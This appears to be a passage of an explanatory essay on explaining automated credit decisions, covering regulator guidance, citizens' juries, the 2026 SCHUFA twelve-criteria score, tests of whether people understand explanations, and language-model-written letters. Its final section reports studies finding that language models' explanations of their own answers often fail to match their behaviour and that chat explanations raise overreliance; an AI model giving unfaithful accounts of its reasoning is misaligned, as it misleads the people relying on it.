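| Responsibility | who built and runs the system, and whom to ask for a review | telephone the right person |
| Data | which data the organisation used, and how | discover the debt that isn't hers |
| Fairness | steps taken to avoid bias | judge whether to suspect discrimination |
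| Safety and performance | how accurate and reliable the system is | judge how often the lender gets it wrong |
| Impact | the effects of the system on people and society | see what a refusal could mean for her |

Most explanation tools cover only the first row, but the applicant would use the third to find the error and the second to get it corrected. The guidance suggests that an organisation choose which of the six to give first, based on circumstances such as the sector, the urgency, the audience and how much the decision affects the person, and make the rest available in further layers.

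The philosopher Oliver Buchholz gives this approach a theoretical basis in *A Means-End Account of Explainable AI* (2023). Buchholz argues that people disagree about what should be explained, to whom and why, and that different answers call for different tools. On this view, whether an explanation is sufficient depends on what the person needs to do with it. "You would have got the loan without the debt" may be enough for someone who wants to reapply, but someone who wants to dispute the debt needs to know who reported it. An applicant who suspects discrimination needs figures about other applicants, which an explanation of her own score will not contain.

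This is the most useful of the three standards because it can be tested. However, an organisation could choose whichever purpose is easiest to serve. A lender, for example, might decide that its customers only want advice on reapplying. To prevent this, somebody has to set a minimum purpose in advance. For a serious refusal, that should probably be helping the person decide whether to accept or dispute it. An applicant who gets poor advice on reapplying can ask for better advice later, but she won't know to question the refusal if she never learns that her file is wrong.

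### What two citizens' juries preferred

The UK regulator also helped set up two citizens' juries in 2019 as part of the same project. Each jury was made up of 18 ordinary people, who spent five days hearing evidence, discussing it and voting. The jurors considered AI systems for diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and deciding whether to charge people accused of a crime or offer them a place on a rehabilitation programme.

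*Trading Off Accuracy and Explainability in AI Decision-Making* (Sabine van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes a study in which participants could choose among three systems for each task. One was less accurate than a human expert but fully explained its outputs, one was about as accurate as the expert and gave partial explanations, and one was more accurate but gave no explanations.

For the two medical tasks, jurors preferred accuracy to explanations. They thought mainly about the consequences of a wrong decision for patients and about making the health service more efficient. In recruitment and criminal justice, they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. Some wanted people to be able to learn from a decision and improve their prospects, which matters more to a rejected job applicant than to someone having a stroke. Jurors also thought explanations would help humans find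 and correct bias.

After a week of discussion, 36 members of the public reached roughly the same position as the philosophers, whose case for accuracy also rests mostly on medicine. But the organisers had designed the choices so that more explanation meant less accuracy. If Rudin is right that such trade-offs are rare for data like that in job applications, the jurors would not have had to give up either one for those decisions. The juries voted on how much explanation there should be, but didn't test whether anyone could use it.

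### Twelve criteria and 999 points

Germany has been running a much larger test since March. SCHUFA, the credit bureau in several of the court cases about explanation, holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult in the country. Its older explanations did not work well. Pfitzer (2026), in *Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score*, describes one of the disputed letters, sent to a man in October 2023. His estimated probability of meeting his obligations ranged from 2.13% to 22.43% for enquiries by the same bank, and the letter didn't explain the difference.

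On 17 March 2026 SCHUFA launched a new score. According to *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* (Huertas, 2026), it uses twelve criteria instead of about 250 data attributes. Each criterion earns points, and the points add up to a score between 100 and 999. *Neuerungen bei der Schufa* (Jäger, 2026) lists all twelve criteria.

| Criterion | Points | What earns the most |
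|---|---|---|
| Payment defaults | 100–264 | having none |
| Bank and credit card enquiries and new contracts in the past year | 0–117 | few or none |
| Other enquiries in the past year, for example by online shops | 0–99 | at most one |
| Time at current address | 0–94 | 20 years or more |
| Age of oldest credit card | 0–81 | an old card |
| Age of oldest bank contract | 0–69 | an old contract |
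| Instalment loans taken out in the past year | 0–66 | none |
| Longest remaining term of an instalment loan | 0–61 | three years or less, or no such loan |
| Mortgage or guarantee | 0–55 | having one |
| Identity check | 0–38 | having passed one |
| Age of newest credit line | 0–36 | more than two years, or no credit line |
| Status of instalment loans | 0–19 | a loan repaid as agreed |

The model is interpretable by any definition. It is even easier to follow than the fictional lender's formula because it requires no multiplication. SCHUFA promises that people will be able to calculate their own score "without any statistical expertise", and a free online account gives them access to their data and an explanation tool.

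People can use the table to predict how a change would affect their score. A homeowner with the full 999 points who moves after 25 years loses all 94 points for her address and drops to 905. If she sells the house, pays off the mortgage and rents, she loses another 55 points and ends up with 850, even though she has paid every bill on time throughout.

The table also shows that the payment record affects the score less than many people might expect. A record without payment defaults earns 264 points, the most for any criterion, but even a record with a settled default earns at least 100. The payment record therefore accounts for 164 of the 899 points between the lowest and highest scores, or about 18%. In principle, somebody who has never missed a payment could score anything from 264 to 999.

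The effect of a settled default shrinks in steps. SCHUFA gives 100 points once somebody has paid the debt, 135 after a year and 152 after two years, and deletes the record after three. A false record of a settled debt would lower a person's score by 164 points at first, by 129 after a year and by 112 after two years. If the debt is still open, SCHUFA calculates no score and only tells companies that a default exists.

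If the refused applicant's namesake owed the money in Germany, the applicant would have no points to add up. Paying the other woman's debt would get her a score, but with only the minimum 100 points for her payment record. Seeing the entry itself would help her, and she can now look it up on her phone before she applies for anything.

### What people complained about

vzbv, the federation of German consumer organisations, reviewed cases that local advice centres had recorded between March and May. According to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), some people saw their rating fall although neither their finances nor their payment habits had changed. Ratings of "excellent" became "good", "acceptable" or worse. People who asked why received general descriptions of the method, and one man found that nobody addressed his specific questions.

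Others couldn't get their data traced or corrected. One man was told he would have to pay for an official certificate to correct the record of how long he had lived at his address, and he never found out where the wrong entry came from. Another wrote in early April to request information and a correction, and reported a month later that he had received no reply. Several people objected to the criteria themselves, including one who asked, "What does my flat have to do with my finances?"

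The review is qualitative. The advice centres wrote up cases they found particularly noteworthy, and vzbv states in a footnote that these cases don't show how common such problems are. SCHUFA's figures, however, show that many people had reason to ask questions. According to company figures reported by Huertas, 83% of people stayed in the same class, 9% moved up and 8% moved down, mostly from "excellent" to "good". That 8% is about 5.4 million of 68 million people.

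Most of these people could have read the twelve criteria. The criteria didn't help because those whose rating fell wanted to compare their score with their old one. The new tool shows which criteria earned few points, but it can't explain a change from a score that SCHUFA calculated with a different method. SCHUFA correctly answered that the two scores aren't comparable, and an old score of 98.5% doesn't correspond to 985 points. But that answer doesn't explain why someone's rating went from "excellent" to "acceptable". This difficulty should fade as people build up a history under the new score. *Neuer Schufa-Score* (Hesse, 2026) links to a report from September that the free account will show how a score develops over time.

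The man with the wrong address record understood his score well enough to find an error. He needed to know where the entry came from and to reach somebody with the power to change it, and simplifying the formula didn't help with either. vzbv's *Verbrauchergerechtes Bonitäts-Scoring* separately recommends that bureaus be the main point of contact for such problems, employ enough staff to deal with them, and notify people whenever a company reports a default. The refused applicant would then have heard about her namesake's debt before it led the lender to turn her down.

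Someone who asks about the flat wants a justification. The table shows that time at an address can be worth 94 points, but not why it should count. SCHUFA presumably found that people who stay longer at one address are more likely to pay, which is the kind of statistical reason that Miller says people find unconvincing. It may still be a good reason, and a bureau could support it by publishing default rates for people with long and short stays. SCHUFA instead stresses that only the combination of all twelve criteria is meaningful, which doesn't explain why time at an address is one of them.

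Some of the objections were partly mistaken, which suggests that people hadn't fully understood the explanation either. One man thought the score rewarded living on credit, because an old credit card earns points. Someone who has never borrowed misses out on 55 points for a mortgage and gets 9 instead of 19 for loan status, but also gets the full 163 points for having no recent instalment loans, no long repayments ahead and no new credit line. Another man, who had more than €300,000 in cash, felt wronged by his score of 695, but none of the twelve criteria concerns savings.

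SCHUFA has answered several of the criticisms. One is that the score is unfair to young people, who can't have had a bank account for decades. Jäger reports SCHUFA's reply that two-thirds of those aged 18 to 25 are rated "good" or "excellent" and that a score can improve quickly. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kreditverträge* cites a consumer advice centre that considers this complaint only partly justified. SCHUFA also says that it now counts several enquiries within 28 days as one and has cut the weight of enquiries from 40% of the old bank score to about 20%. This agrees with the table, where enquiries account for at most 216 of 999 points. According to vzbv, SCHUFA is working on the problem that people lose points when they switch to a cheaper provider.

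### A good explanation of another score

A bank may also refuse somebody because of a score she has never seen. In September, the German news organisations NDR and *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that SCHUFA had been selling banks a separate mortgage score since summer 2025. Hesse writes that banks request it about 300 times a week, and that some large customers can also get information from a pool of 40 further criteria. The mortgage score uses different characteristics and weights, according to *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a comment in the trade publication IT Finanzmagazin.

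SCHUFA denies breaking a promise. It says it never announced that it would offer only one score, and that the new one replaces six older industry-specific scores. IT Finanzmagazin agrees that banks need more than one model, since a bank that judged a €500,000 mortgage like a €5,000 consumer loan would have a serious problem. But it objects that consumers can't see the additional models.

The change to the new score is also slow. SCHUFA says that about a quarter of the companies that bought its industry scores now use the new one. It expects about half to use it by the end of 2026 and has given the rest until the end of 2028, partly because banks must first notify their supervisors and get approval. Until then, a customer's account may accurately explain the new score, and she may understand all twelve criteria, but her bank can still refuse her based on an older score with many more.

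Even when the bank uses the new score, it may set its own threshold and also consider an applicant's income and spending, so an applicant who knows she has 850 points doesn't know whether that is enough. In June vzbv also asked whether Germany's new scoring rules would reliably cover every credit score that companies buy. An explanation for a refused customer first has to establish which score the company used.

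### Four tests

SCHUFA's redesign shows that publishing a simple model doesn't guarantee that people can use the explanation. A lender or bureau has at least four ways to test whether they can.

| Test | What a researcher would ask the applicant | How she could pass without understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | Why did the lender refuse you? | by repeating the letter |
| Predicting | Would you get the loan if you earned €700 more? | by guessing |
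| Finding an error | Is anything in this letter wrong? | by objecting to everything |
| Deciding | Will you ask for a review? | by always asking for one |

The first test is to ask people to restate the explanation in their own words, as doctors already do when they give patients instructions. It takes little effort and identifies letters that nobody can follow. But an applicant can report that her "debt-to-income ratio" was too high without knowing what the term means. Restatements are also hard to assess when people misjudge how much they understand. In *Information That Matters*, published in 2025, Timothée Schmude and colleagues interviewed people without AI expertise about two systems, one for predicting employment and one for monitoring health. Participants asked any questions they liked and received spoken answers. They became more confident, but they had trouble assessing how much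 they had understood, and some tried to leave the understanding to someone else.

Understanding is harder to fake when people have to predict a system's decisions. Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne used this test in *Features of Explainability*, a 2022 experiment with 127 volunteers. Participants saw a simple AI system's decisions with a counterfactual explanation, a causal explanation or no explanation, and then predicted its decisions in new cases. Those who had seen counterfactuals predicted more accurately than those without explanations, but no more accurately than those who had seen causal ones. Participants nevertheless found counterfactuals more satisfying than causal explanations and trusted them more. A lender that chose its letters by customer satisfaction would therefore have preferred counterfactuals, even though the experiment found that they gave no advantage in understanding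 over causal explanations.

In the same experiment, people understood explanations about categories more easily than explanations about quantities. "With no unpaid debt" may therefore work better in a refusal letter than "with €700 more a month", even though both are true.

A prediction test needs carefully chosen cases. If a model approves eight in ten applicants, somebody who answers "approved" every time gets 80% right. Researchers can avoid this by using equal numbers of approvals and refusals, so that guessing gives 50%, and then correcting for it:

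corrected score = (share right − 0.5) / 0.5

Someone who predicts 70% of cases correctly scores 0.4, which is two-fifths of the way from guessing to perfect prediction. The cases should also be fairly close to the threshold, because anyone can predict that a millionaire with no debts will get a small loan.

*SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a survey of Germans by the comparison website Verivox in which only about one person in ten had a mostly correct idea of how SCHUFA assesses people. On average, respondents were wrong about more than half of the statements they judged. Many believed that a high income or savings would raise their score, and most had never looked it up. The report came out the day after the new SCHUFA score launched, before most people could have seen it, so it doesn't show whether the new tool helps, but it gives Verivox a baseline. If the same questions produced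 the same mistakes in 2027, the twelve criteria would have made little difference to what the public understands, however clear they seem.

For the third test, a researcher puts a mistake into the explanation or the data and sees who notices. The refused applicant has an advantage over the participants in the hiring experiment, because the file is about her own life. A fairer experiment would ask volunteers for facts about themselves, change one fact in half of their letters, and compare how often people object to altered letters and to correct ones. If 70% of people with altered letters object and 65% of people with correct letters do too, the letter has mostly made people suspicious.

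The fourth test comes closest to what she needs. She should ask for a review if

q × V > c

where q is the chance that a review will overturn the refusal, V is what that would be worth to her, and c is the cost in time and trouble. Say V is €300 and c is €40, so a review is worthwhile if q is above about 13%. Suppose again that 100 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong and that a review corrects every mistake. With no further information, q is 10% for everyone. A sensible applicant would give up, and all 100 mistakes would stand.

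Now the lender names the debt in its letters. Of the 100 wrong refusals, 80 involve a debt that belongs to someone else. Those 80 people won't recognise the debt, so they can be almost certain of winning a review. Among the other 920 people there are 20 mistakes, so their q is about 2% and they can reasonably decide not to ask for a review. Adding this one sentence leads to 80 corrections and no pointless reviews, but it doesn't help the remaining 20 people who were wrongly refused, who would need to see more of their files.

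People don't calculate like this when they receive a refusal letter, but an explanation can still lead them to a better or worse decision. In the Irish court study, the general description of the AI made people less willing to appeal but didn't help them judge the ruling, so it fails the fourth test even if everyone can restate it.

### When a language model writes the explanation

A lender could use a language model to turn its records into a letter and to answer any questions the letter leaves open. This would suit the social side of explanation that Miller describes. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), Gaole He and colleagues compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat interface for people judging loan applications. The chat interface gave people a better understanding of the AI system and more trust in it. But people relied too much on the system with either interface,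 and a version of the chat interface that used a language model made this worse. Gaole He and colleagues suspect that the cause is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they understand something better than they do.

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people language models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy, and longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no better. Changing the wording to match the model's confidence narrowed the gap between people's estimates and the models' actual accuracy, so a writer of refusal letters could reduce the problem by stating doubts plainly and keeping the letters short.

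The prediction test also works on explanations that language models give of their own answers. Yanda Chen and colleagues developed a version of it in a 2023 paper, *Do Models Explain Themselves?* Suppose a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. The researchers put such related questions to the model and calculated

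precision = answers that match the reader's expectation / answers the explanation led the reader to expect

The language models of the time gave explanations with low precision, and the explanations that people found plausible were no more precise than others. Newer models may do better. In 2025 Marvin Limpijankit and colleagues extended the method to longer texts. They found that explanations helped people predict how a model would summarise news, but that there was much more room for improvement with medical suggestions.

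The fictional lender could run this check on every letter before sending it. If a language model wrote that the lender refuses people with unpaid debts, a reader would expect it to refuse anyone with an unpaid debt. But the lender's formula approves people with one debt if their income is high enough, so the sentence is false and the lender should rewrite it. "At your income, the unpaid debt made the difference" would pass. The lender would still have to add the name of the company that reported the debt, the date, and a telephone number for people who don't recognise the debt. These details should all come from its records, not from the language model.
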